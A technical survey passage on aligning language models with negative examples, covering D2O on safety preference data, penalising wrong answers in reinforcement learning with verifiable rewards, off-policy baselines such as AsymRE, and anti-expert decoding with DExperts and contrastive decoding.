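D2O discards the chosen responses in safety data because many of them are harmful. *Negating Negatives* gives these shares of preference pairs, based on safety labels:

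| Pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2 safety training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen response safe, rejected response unsafe | 37% | 18% |
| Both safe | 16% | 47% |
| Both unsafe | 47% | 35% |

Kumar and colleagues' judge model classified 82% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe, compared with 47% here. The judge may have been stricter than the human labellers, or the two papers may have used different releases of the dataset.

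An automatic toxicity classifier flagged about 34% of the chosen responses in one dataset and 8% in the other, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the higher figure belongs to PKU-SafeRLHF or HH-RLHF. It probably belongs to PKU-SafeRLHF, where the classifier flagged 41% of all responses. If it had flagged only 8% of the chosen responses there, it would have had to flag 73% of the rejected ones, which is unlikely because it flagged only 47% of the responses that humans had labelled unsafe.

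That last number is also a problem for D2O, which relies on the unsafe labels. If the classifier flags 47% of the supposedly unsafe responses and 41% of all responses, either it misses a lot of harm or many of the labels are wrong. *Negating Negatives* argues that people identify bad answers more reliably than good ones, but acknowledges that it did not study noise in the rejected samples.

### How D2O works

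D2O starts with a prompt and one response that humans have labelled unsafe. The model then writes $K=11$ new responses to the same prompt. For this step only, the researchers put a moral instruction in front of the prompt, such as a request to avoid anything dangerous, illegal or racist. Using 11 such instructions and 14,016 prompts, they generated 154,176 responses.

The researchers then remove the instruction and train the model on the plain prompt. The loss contrasts the average of the model's own responses, $y_1,\dots,y_K$, with the rejected sample, $y_r$:

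$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{D2O}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\overline{\Delta}_{-}-\alpha\,\Delta_{+}(y_r)\big)$$

Here $\Delta_{+}(y_r)$ is the log-likelihood of the rejected sample under the model being trained minus its log-likelihood under a reference model, $\pi_+$. The term $\overline{\Delta}_{-}$ is the same difference averaged over $y_1,\dots,y_K$, but measured against another reference model, $\pi_-$.

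The loss uses two reference models, $\pi_-$ and $\pi_+$. It rewards the trained model for making its own responses more likely than $\pi_-$ does and the rejected sample less likely than $\pi_+$ does. $\pi_-$ should be a relatively harmful model, such as the original, and $\pi_+$ should be a safer one, such as a copy from the previous epoch. The model's own responses can come from a separate mixture of its versions at different stages of training.

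In the main experiments, both reference models were the original Alpaca. A variant that gradually updated $\pi_+$ during training reduced harmfulness a little less, to −3.90, but lost less helpfulness.

With a single reference model and $\alpha=\beta$, D2O is DPO with an average over 11 self-generated responses in place of the chosen response. It is therefore a joint pairwise objective, even though the only human labels are rejections. The loss stays the same if the self-generated responses and the rejected sample all become less likely by the same factor, so it does not rule out likelihood displacement.

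Averaging changes how training handles a bad self-generated response. Suppose the model has written two responses, and the log-likelihood of one has risen by 20 while that of the other has fallen by 20. If each were paired with a rejected sample whose log-likelihood had not changed, DPO would give 88% of the upward push to the response that fell, because it concentrates on pairs with a small or negative margin. DPO would therefore favour the wrong response if the one that fell were harmful, whereas D2O gives each response 50% of the push.

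*Negating Negatives* also gives a theoretical argument that the preference probability in D2O is an upper bound on the average probability in DPO. This inequality does not always hold. For example, if the quantities inside the sigmoid are −4 and 0, the sigmoid of their average is 0.12, but the average of their sigmoids is 0.26. However, D2O's loss is never higher than the average loss of the separate pairs, because $-\log\sigma$ is convex. Neither inequality implies that the resulting model will be safer.

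### D2O's results on Alpaca

The main experiment used one pair for each of the 14,016 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. D2O used only the rejected sample from each pair. Two models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF labels produced the harmfulness and helpfulness scores, and GPT-4 determined the win rate by comparing responses with those of the original Alpaca.

| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Win rate |
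| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| Fine-tuning on human-chosen responses | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35.1% |
| DPO, same 14,016 pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| Fine-tuning on self-generated responses | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.7% |
| DPO, all 297,394 pairs | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

D2O reduced harmfulness more than DPO did, even though DPO used about 21 times as many pairs. Helpfulness fell by 1.31 points, roughly as much as with DPO. D2O did not reduce Alpaca's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while fine-tuning on the self-generated responses cut it from 38.6 to 27.0.

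The evaluation favours safety, because GPT-4 was told to prioritise harmlessness and the harm scorer was trained on labels from the same dataset as D2O's rejected samples. Two human raters who did not know which model wrote each answer also judged D2O the most harmless on 200 prompts, and about as helpful as DPO trained on the full data. The result also depends on tuning. Modest changes to $\alpha$ and $\beta$ moved D2O's harmfulness score between about −2.3 and −6.2, and at the worst setting D2O was less safe than DPO trained on the full data.

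D2O also worked on Qwen2-1.5B, reducing harmfulness from 5.61 to −3.81, while DPO reduced it only to 4.30. Phi-3-mini had less room to improve because it had already undergone preference training, and D2O only moved its score from −14.93 to −15.13. Fine-tuning Phi-3-mini on its own instructed responses, without any rejected samples, reached −15.50 and scored better on helpfulness.

### Positive information in the anchor

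D2O counts as negative-only training because humans label only rejected outputs. But its ablations, in which the researchers remove one part of the method at a time, show that much of the benefit comes from parts other than the rejected outputs.

| Version of D2O on Alpaca | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| No new responses sampled during training | −4.21 | −13.12 | 61.8% |
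| Separate DPO pairs instead of an average | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| No self-generated responses | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| Self-generated responses without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

Removing the moral instructions worsened results more than removing the self-generated responses altogether. Without the instructions, harmfulness improved by only 0.27 points, about 5% of the full method's gain. Alpaca's ordinary answers to harmful questions are often harmful, so anchoring the model to them keeps it close to the behaviour that training should remove.

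The same model writes safer answers when given the moral instructions, and training teaches it to give such answers without them. The instructions are a form of positive supervision. They describe acceptable behaviour in a few sentences, which the model uses to write 154,176 examples. This depends on the model already being able to follow the instructions.

Training on rejected samples alone, without self-generated responses, also helps. This version uses an NPO-type loss and gets about 40% of the full gain. It performs almost the same as DPO on the same pairs, with a harmfulness score of −0.91 against DPO's −1.02 and similar helpfulness and win rates. On this dataset, the human-chosen responses therefore added almost nothing to what the model learned from the rejected ones, which is good evidence for the paper's argument about noisy labels. The result also shows that a bounded loss and a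 low learning rate can prevent collapse during one short training run without a separate anchor.

Fine-tuning on the instructed responses alone improved the harmfulness score by 2.80 points, and fine-tuning on the rejected samples alone improved it by 2.27. D2O, which uses both, improved it by 5.63, slightly more than the sum. The scale is arbitrary and the training settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model learns partly different things from the two sources.

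A useful control would contrast the responses Alpaca wrote with moral instructions against those it wrote without them, using no human labels. If this worked as well as D2O, the human-labelled rejected samples would be unnecessary. *Negating Negatives* argues that these labels matter, citing DPO's much better result with human-rejected responses (−2.97) than with pairs labelled by GPT-3.5 (−0.73). But the preferred responses also differed, since only the first run used answers written under moral instructions.

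The averaging helps too, judging by the gap between −4.27 and −2.97, though the separate pairs preserved nearly all of Alpaca's helpfulness. More self-generated responses also helped the model stay useful. With $K=1$, D2O was already less harmful than DPO on the same prompts but considerably less helpful, and results improved up to about $K=9$. Better positive examples mainly improve helpfulness. Using GPT-4o to select higher-quality responses for Phi-3-mini raised helpfulness from −2.16 to 0.78 but barely changed harmfulness.

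### Later methods and their anchors

Training with very few accepted samples can still cause the model to collapse. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) trained Pythia-6.9B on HH-RLHF after discarding 99% of the accepted samples. The win rate fell to 22.6% with KTO and 5.6% with the paper's own method, and both models produced repeated and meaningless tokens. Discarding 99% of the rejected samples instead gave win rates of about 48%. Adjusting the weighting raised the win rate with few accepted samples to as much as 57%, which fits Ethayarajh and colleagues' finding that a few heavily weighted accepted samples can replace many.

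In *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) applied two unlearning losses, gradient ascent and NPO, to all the rejected samples in a SafeRLHF preference dataset, and then to a weighted selection chosen by their own method, U2A. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. An attack succeeds if the model complies with a harmful request, as judged by keywords.

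| Training | Reward | Successful attacks | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −19.8 | 97% | 7.6 |
| Gradient ascent on all rejected samples | −18.0 | 98% | 20.4 |
| NPO on all rejected samples | −18.0 | 96% | 11.2 |
| Gradient ascent with U2A | −7.6 | 25% | 17.9 |
| NPO with U2A | −13.8 | 78% | 20.2 |

Pushing down every rejected sample barely affected safety. U2A estimates how much the model's average reward $J$ would change if training lowered the likelihood of a given sample:

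$$\Delta J\approx-\frac{\omega}{2}\,\nabla J^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}$$

Here $\omega$ is the sample's weight and $\mathcal{L}$ is its unlearning loss. A sample is worth using only if making it less likely also moves the model towards higher reward. Unlearning some groups of rejected samples had the opposite effect and made the model worse.

Feng and colleagues describe U2A as relying only on negative samples, but choosing those samples requires a reward function, which contains information about good answers as well as bad ones. The reward function provides some of the guidance that moral instructions provide in D2O. The increase in perplexity also suggests that the safer models may have lost some fluency.

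On UltraFeedback, gradient ascent with U2A had about the same length-adjusted win rate as DPO for two of the three models and a higher one for the third, Llama 2. On SafeRLHF, it had no clear advantage over standard methods with Llama 2. Feng and colleagues attributed this to the lack of guidance about what to generate, and found that adding positive samples improved U2A further.

Other successors to D2O also have the model write the good answers. *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (Xu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer than 50 human annotations. The model writes a safe answer under one set of constraints and a deliberately toxic answer under another. Ordinary likelihood training then makes the safe answer more likely, and a token-level unlikelihood penalty makes the toxic one less likely, skipping any opening words the two answers share. This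 is no longer negative-only training, because the model also learns directly from the safe answers.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the closest successor to D2O, uses complaints from real users. It draws on a dataset of ChatGPT conversations, in which GPT-4 had identified user dissatisfaction in about 12% and satisfaction in only 5%. The reply that disappointed the user becomes the rejected response. The current model then sees the user's complaint and an instruction to improve, and writes a new reply, which becomes the chosen response in an ordinary DPO pair.

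The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B after two rounds of training. WildBench consists of difficult requests from real users. Iterative DPO is a baseline in which the model writes both responses.

| Training | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.7 | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| Warm start on 491 pairs | 49.1 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| Warm start, then iterative DPO | 46.2 | 35.8% | 37.1% |
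| Warm start, then DRIFT | 51.7 | 46.6% | 42.7% |

The warm start explains much of the AlpacaEval gain. It uses pairs from 491 conversations in which a revised reply satisfied the user, so it includes positive human feedback. After adjustment for length, DRIFT added less than one point to the score reached with the warm start. On WildBench, however, most of the improvement came after the warm start.

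Unlike D2O, DRIFT lost little when the model wrote its new responses without being given the complaint or the instruction. This is probably because Qwen2.5 usually answers ordinary requests well, so its normal output is better than the replies that users complained about, whereas Alpaca's normal answers to harmful requests were no better than the rejected ones. DRIFT also worked on UltraFeedback, where Wang and colleagues replaced the original chosen responses with the model's own and kept the rejected ones. Qwen2.5-14B's WildBench score rose from 55.1 to 59.3.

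## Penalising wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Paying people to label rejected samples is expensive, but in mathematics and programming a computer program can check a model's answers, so every mistake provides a rejected sample without human labelling. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models only by penalising their wrong answers. The models improved almost as much as they did under standard reinforcement learning.

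Later experiments suggest that this finding holds best for models that already solve a fair share of the problems and learn from answers they have just written. It fails when correct answers are rare, and emphasising mistakes is risky when they come from an older version of the model. Even in good conditions, a long training run can undo the gains.

### Splitting the objective in two

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks them, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution. A correct answer earns a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1, and every token in the answer gets the same reward. DeepSeek used this approach to train R1, its reasoning model of 2025. Training minimises

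$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]}_{\text{PSR}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]}_{\text{NSR}}$$

Zhu and colleagues call the first part positive sample reinforcement (PSR) and the second negative sample reinforcement (NSR). PSR resembles supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. NSR is negative-only training with on-policy samples.

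The two parts have the same goal. If a model is right 60% of the time, it is wrong 40% of the time, and lowering the second number to 30% raises the first to 70%. Averaged over every answer the model could write, the two gradients are therefore identical. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, express this as

$$p\,\nabla_S=-(1-p)\,\nabla_F$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers, $\nabla_S$ is the average gradient of the log-likelihood over correct answers, and $\nabla_F$ is the same average over wrong ones. PSR and NSR still produce different models, mainly because training works with small samples. Zhu and colleagues drew eight answers per problem.

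### One update on four tokens

Suppose a model has four candidates for the next token, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. It writes the first one, and the answer turns out to be wrong. If $y$ is the token it wrote and $v$ is any other token, NSR changes the logits in proportion to

$$\Delta z_y=-\pi_y(1-\pi_y),\qquad \Delta z_v=\pi_y\,\pi_v$$

With a step size of 1, the changes are −0.25, +0.15, +0.075 and +0.025. The table compares the result with a PSR update in which the model wrote the second token and the answer was correct.

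| Token | Before | NSR, penalising the first token | PSR, reinforcing the second token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 50% | 41% | 43% |
| Second | 30% | 37% | 37% |
| Third | 15% | 17% | 14% |
| Fourth | 5% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

The second token's probability reaches 37% either way. But PSR lowers the probability of the third token, which might also lead to a correct answer, while NSR raises it. Over many updates, PSR concentrates probability on whichever correct answers the model happened to write early.

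NSR's weakness is that it doesn't indicate which token is right. Each of the other tokens gains probability in proportion to what it already has. If only the fourth token is correct, it gains 0.4 percentage points from this update, while the second token, which is also wrong, gains almost 7. The model then has to write the second and third tokens and be penalised for them before the fourth becomes likely. A correct step that the model gives one chance in a million remains too unlikely for it to produce. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe NSR as refining a model's existing knowledge.

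The experiments used a slightly different loss, which divides each token's probability by the probability it had when the model wrote the answer. This removes the factor $\pi_y$ from the first update, so the logits change by −0.5, +0.3, +0.15 and +0.05 whenever the model writes the wrong token. The model writes that token half the time, so the average change is the same as before.

In this form, NSR is gradient ascent on the ordinary loss, the method that makes models collapse in machine unlearning. Unlearning keeps penalising the same text however improbable it becomes, while NSR penalises an answer only when the model writes it, which happens less often as the answer becomes less probable. In eight attempts at a problem, an answer with a probability of 50% turns up about four times, while one with a probability of 1% turns up about once in every 12 sets of eight. Clipping also sets the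 gradient on a token to zero once training has lowered the token's probability by 20%, until the model writes new answers. Zhu and colleagues used no KL penalty with NSR and found that this gave better results.

### Accuracy with one attempt and with many

The main measure in these experiments is Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. To estimate it, researchers sample $n$ answers per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and average the following over all problems:

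$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@$k$ is the chance that a random selection of $k$ answers includes a correct one. With four answers, one of them correct, Pass@2 is $1-3/6=0.5$.

Pass@k at large $k$ measures whether a model finds a solution at least occasionally. A model that always solves one of two problems and never solves the other scores 50% at every $k$. A model that solves each problem half the time also has a Pass@1 of 50%, but its Pass@256 is nearly 100%.

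Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. For comparison, they used PPO and GRPO, two standard algorithms that learn from both correct and wrong answers. GRPO subtracts the average reward for a problem's answers from each answer's reward, so a correct answer counts for more when correct answers are rare.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
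| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PSR | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| NSR | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, NSR achieved 93% of PPO's improvement in Pass@1 and kept the original model's Pass@256. PSR did well with one attempt but fell below the original model with four or more. The model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, dropped quickly under PSR but stayed close to its original level under NSR.

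The AIME results are weaker evidence than they look because the competition has only 30 problems a year. At Pass@256, NSR solved 16 problems, GRPO 15 and the untrained model 14. Some successes in 256 attempts may also be lucky guesses, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The MATH results cover far more problems and show that NSR preserved the range of problems the model could solve but did not extend it.

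Weighted-REINFORCE, the last row, keeps both terms but multiplies the PSR term by 0.1, so a correct answer earns +0.1 and a wrong one still earns −1. It matched PPO's Pass@1 on MATH while keeping nearly all of the original Pass@256. On a third benchmark, AMC23, its Pass@1 was 62.0%, equal to PPO's and above NSR's 60.9%.

### Reaching an ability the model already has

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. They trained it in the mode without reasoning, knowing that the same network could do much better with reasoning.

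| Qwen3-4B on MATH | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning mode, no further training | 94.5 | 97.8 |
| Non-reasoning mode after NSR | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| Non-reasoning mode after GRPO | 93.9 | 98.2 |

Both methods brought the weaker mode up to the level of the stronger one. PSR did not improve the weaker mode, and it made Pass@k considerably worse on MATH and AMC23. Zhu and colleagues explain that PSR reinforces the model's dominant behaviour, here the short answers, even when the model has a better one available. The experimental setup favours NSR because the model already had the better behaviour, so training could bring it out by redistributing probability.

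Much of the later work concerns limitations they had already listed. They tested only Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics, and used only rewards that mark an answer as right or wrong. NSR's performance also declined noticeably after hundreds of updates, while Weighted-REINFORCE's did not. They suggest using NSR as a warm-up before standard training.

### Other models and unfamiliar tasks

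In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a general-purpose Qwen model and a Llama model. They trained each for 300 steps on mathematics problems or on SynLogic, a collection of synthetic logic puzzles. Their baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. For NSR they ignored the correct answers, and for PSR the wrong ones.

| Model and test | Before training | Both kinds of answer | Wrong answers only | Correct answers only |
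| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |

NSR worked about as well as PSR on mathematics, but only PSR improved the models on the logic puzzles. Wu and colleagues conclude that NSR needs a model that is already good at the task. But NSR gave Llama more than two thirds of the full improvement on mathematics, even though they count Llama as poorly matched to it.

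The solve rate may explain the pattern better. By the identity above, $\nabla_F$ is $p/(1-p)$ times as long as $\nabla_S$. If a model solves 40% of problems, the average wrong answer carries about two thirds as much signal as the average correct one. At 1.5%, it carries about one sixty-sixth. When correct answers are this rare, as on the logic puzzles, a single wrong answer still changes the model about as much as a single correct one, but nearly all of the change from the wrong answer is noise.

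Qwen's large gain on mathematics also overstates the effect of penalising wrong answers. When Wu and colleagues rewarded Qwen's answers at random, its MATH-500 score still rose from 40.8 to 57.5, and rewarding only incorrect answers raised it to 57.0. More than half of the gain from NSR therefore did not require knowing which answers were wrong. Qwen had probably seen some of these problems before, since it could complete 21% of them word for word from the first 60% of the text. Llama could do so for only 4%, and random rewards lowered its score to 26.8. Llama's smaller gain from NSR is therefore better evidence that models learn from being penalised for mistakes.

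### Garbled output and long runs

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared NSR, PSR and DAPO on three models, again for 300 steps. The results depended heavily on the starting model:

| Model | NSR | PSR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
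| Qwen3-8B-Base | No steady progress, then garbled text | Learned to guess answers without reasoning |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning got worse | Reasoning got worse |

Even on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model from the original study, NSR only matched DAPO's Pass@32. On the distilled DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason by imitating R1, NSR did worse than PSR on the training problems but better on held-out ones. This is some evidence that a model learns something more general from its mistakes than from its successes, though neither method beat training on both.

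The difference in how many updates the two studies made with each batch of answers may matter. Zhu and colleagues made four, while Tang and colleagues made 16, so by the later updates Tang's models were learning from somewhat outdated mistakes.

The garbled text seems to conflict with the four-token example, in which improbable tokens gained almost nothing. Decugis and colleagues, who work mostly at Meta, attribute it to the optimiser. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each parameter's update by the typical size of its gradient. Each wrong answer gives tokens that the model never writes only a tiny upward push, but Adam enlarges these pushes until all such tokens move by about the same amount. Correct answers normally cancel this effect by pushing the tokens down, but NSR trains only on wrong answers, so the effect remains.

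Suppose these improbable tokens have a combined probability of 0.1%, and each update raises their logits by 0.05 relative to the rest. After 100 updates, that probability is about 13%, which is enough to ruin most sentences. Decugis and colleagues found that overweighting failures in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model pushed these tokens in the same direction regardless of the prompt, so the updates no longer distinguished successes from failures.

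A milder emphasis on mistakes may still help. Tang and colleagues got their best validation results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by giving correct answers half the weight of wrong ones. In their tests, Weighted-REINFORCE averaged about one point higher than DAPO across five benchmarks on all three models. But they found that persistently emphasising wrong answers widened the gap between the probabilities computed by the training software and those computed by the separate software that generates the answers, which can destabilise a run. Their own method therefore starts with extra weight on some tokens in wrong answers and gradually removes it.

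Decugis and colleagues recommend starting with equal weights for right and wrong answers, and emphasising wrong answers only if entropy collapses. Their 7B runs gave wrong answers two to three times the normal weight, but their 32B run used only 1.25 times. They also question the link between entropy and diversity, because runs with higher entropy tended to produce less diverse solutions. In their experiments, Pass@100 depended mainly on how much weight training gave to hard problems. NSR changes that weighting too, since problems the model usually fails supply more wrong answers. Some of the Pass@k advantage that Zhu and colleagues attribute to penalising mistakes could come from this shift towards harder problems.

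### Harm to correct answers

Standard algorithms such as GRPO combine both signals, so they can have the problem described earlier for DPO, where lowering the probability of a rejected response can also lower that of a similar accepted one. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this with small Qwen and DeepSeek models in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. For each question they made one GRPO update, measured how the log-likelihood of the correct answers had changed, and reset the model before the next question.

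Training made the correct answers only slightly more likely on many questions, and less likely on some. Removing the penalty on wrong answers often made the gains several times larger. The worst cases were questions where the wrong answers were nearly correct. For example, one question was how many odd primes are less than 30, and the wrong answer listed the primes correctly but left out 29 at the end. Penalising the whole answer also penalised the correct steps it shared with the right answer.

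However, the finished model was slightly better with the penalty, even though the penalty made individual correct answers less likely to gain probability. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 19.1% on five mathematics benchmarks before training, 41.1% after GRPO and 39.8% after training on correct answers alone.

Deng and colleagues then reduced the penalty only on tokens where it was making correct answers less likely. This raised the same model's average to 41.9%. Qwen2.5-3B improved more, from 33.9% to 36.3%, but the whole gain came from AMC, a 40-problem benchmark on which the model solved 19 problems instead of 14.

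The same effect occurs in models that use search tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives two conditions that make it worse: the model already assigns a low probability to the wrong answers, or their internal representations resemble those of correct answers.

### Wrong answers from an older model

Generating answers is slow, especially when each one involves running code or browsing the web, so developers often reuse answers from an earlier version of the model. This makes the data off-policy. NSR then no longer stops on its own, because the old mistakes stay in the data after the model has stopped making them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that naive training on such data keeps pushing the logits of those mistakes towards minus infinity and eventually breaks the model.

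Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how much weight wrong answers should get in this setting. Their method, AsymRE, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y)-V)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the older model that wrote the answers, $r$ is the reward and $V$ is an adjustable baseline. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, then $V=0$ trains only on correct answers and $V=1$ only on wrong ones. With on-policy data, the choice of $V$ does not affect the average update. With off-policy data, it determines where training ends up.

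In the simplest case, where each answer has its own logit, that logit changes at the rate

$$\mu(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)-(\bar r-V)\,\pi_\theta(y)$$

where $\bar r$ is the older model's average reward. As long as $V$ is below $\bar r$, the second term slows an answer down as it becomes more likely. When $V$ reaches $\bar r$, the term disappears and nothing stops the leading answer from taking over.

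Suppose the older model gave correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 20% and wrong answer C 40%, so that $\bar r=0.6$. Arnal and colleagues' formula gives these final probabilities:

| Baseline $V$ | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Putting more emphasis on mistakes reduces variety here, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found with fresh samples. Losing B does no harm in this example, but a language model uses the same parameters for thousands of problems and needs varied answers to keep learning.

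Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, using answers from a model that they replaced only once every 250 steps. Accuracy improved as they raised the baseline towards the average reward, but collapsed when the baseline reached or passed it. In a separate test with Llama, all seven runs with the baseline at the average collapsed, while seven runs with it 0.1 lower, a small change on a scale from −1 to 1, remained stable. So even the usual balance between correct and wrong answers penalised the wrong ones too heavily when the data was this old.

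Arnal and colleagues argue that a model has less to learn from another model's failures, since it might never make those mistakes itself. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) gives a more mechanical explanation. Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ to the objective for every answer, correct or wrong, which amounts to imitating the older model. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and describes the extra term as keeping the model close to the answers in its data. Apart from a constant, this term is the KL penalty in PMPO, which could learn from rejected samples alone only when the penalty was strong enough. AsymRE is therefore stable at least partly because this term keeps the model close to the older one.

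The benefit varies across tasks. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared AsymRE with GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks, where AsymRE averaged 48.4% and GRPO 46.4%. AsymRE scored 9 points higher than GRPO on MATH-500 but lower on AMC23 and both years of AIME, with 14.2% against GRPO's 18.5% on AIME 2025.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* argues that fixes such as a lower baseline or a KL penalty work by partly ignoring wrong answers, which limits how much a model can learn from old data. It proposes a form of importance sampling, which weights each answer by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. If the older model gave a wrong answer 20% of the time and the current one gives it 1% of the time, the weight is 0.05. The penalty therefore fades as the mistake becomes rarer, much as it does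 with fresh samples. The paper reports that this kept training stable without a KL penalty and improved results on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH.

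## Subtracting an undesirable model's predictions during generation

Unlike every method so far, an anti-expert leaves the weights of the model that people use unchanged and acts only during generation. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gave this approach its standard form.

### The DExperts rule

DExperts runs three models on the same text. The base model does the writing, the expert is a model fine-tuned on desirable text, and the anti-expert is one fine-tuned on undesirable text. If their logits for the next token are $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$, the system samples from

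$$\tilde p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(z+\alpha(z^+-z^-)\big)$$

In terms of probabilities, this means

$$\tilde p(v)\;\propto\;p(v)\left(\frac{p^+(v)}{p^-(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the two extra models steer the base model. Suppose there are three candidate tokens and $\alpha$ is 1. Token A gets a score of $0.5\times0.2/0.7\approx0.14$, B gets $0.4\times0.6/0.2=1.2$ and C gets $0.1\times0.2/0.1=0.2$. Dividing each score by the total of 1.54 gives the new probabilities.

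| Token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Result, $\alpha=1$ | Result, $\alpha=2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Token A, the most likely under the base model, becomes the least likely. The adjustment depends only on the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, so it leaves a token's score unchanged if both models find that token equally likely. This is why the expert is useful even when the aim is only to avoid something. If both models were trained on online comments, the features common to all such comments cancel out, leaving mainly the difference between toxic and harmless ones.

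### Tokens that are rare under every model

The ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's can be large even when both probabilities are tiny. For example, a fourth token, D, might have a probability of 0.0001 under the base model, 0.001 under the expert and 0.000001 under the anti-expert. The ratio is then 1,000, so D ends up with about 6% of the probability at a weight of 1 and 96% at a weight of 2. Yet all three models give D a low probability, and their estimates for such rare tokens are too unreliable for a ratio of 1,000 to be trusted.

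In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in a related method, which picks tokens that are much more likely under a large model than under a small "amateur" model. In one of their examples, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of $3\times10^{-9}$ under the large model and $8\times10^{-14}$ under the small one. It was nonsense in context, but it scored higher than any sensible continuation.

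The opposite error also occurs. Both models split "unicorn" into two tokens and, after "unic", gave the correct ending a probability of about 0.99. The difference between their predictions for that ending was therefore almost zero, and bad endings scored higher.

The plausibility threshold fixes both problems. It keeps a token only if

$$p(v)\ge\tau\,\max_w p(w)$$

where $p$ is the large model's probability and $\tau$ is usually 0.1. In the four-token example, with the base model's probabilities, the cutoff is $0.1\times0.5=0.05$, which removes D and keeps the rest. After "unic", only the correct ending survives, so the subtraction cannot affect the choice. DExperts has a similar safeguard. It considers only the base model's most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 90%.

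Such a filter also limits what an anti-expert can prevent, so subtraction works best where the main model spreads probability across several tokens. If the main model gives an undesirable token a probability of 0.95, no other token can reach the cutoff of 0.095, and the anti-expert has no influence at that step.

### Amateurs, anti-experts and bad prompts

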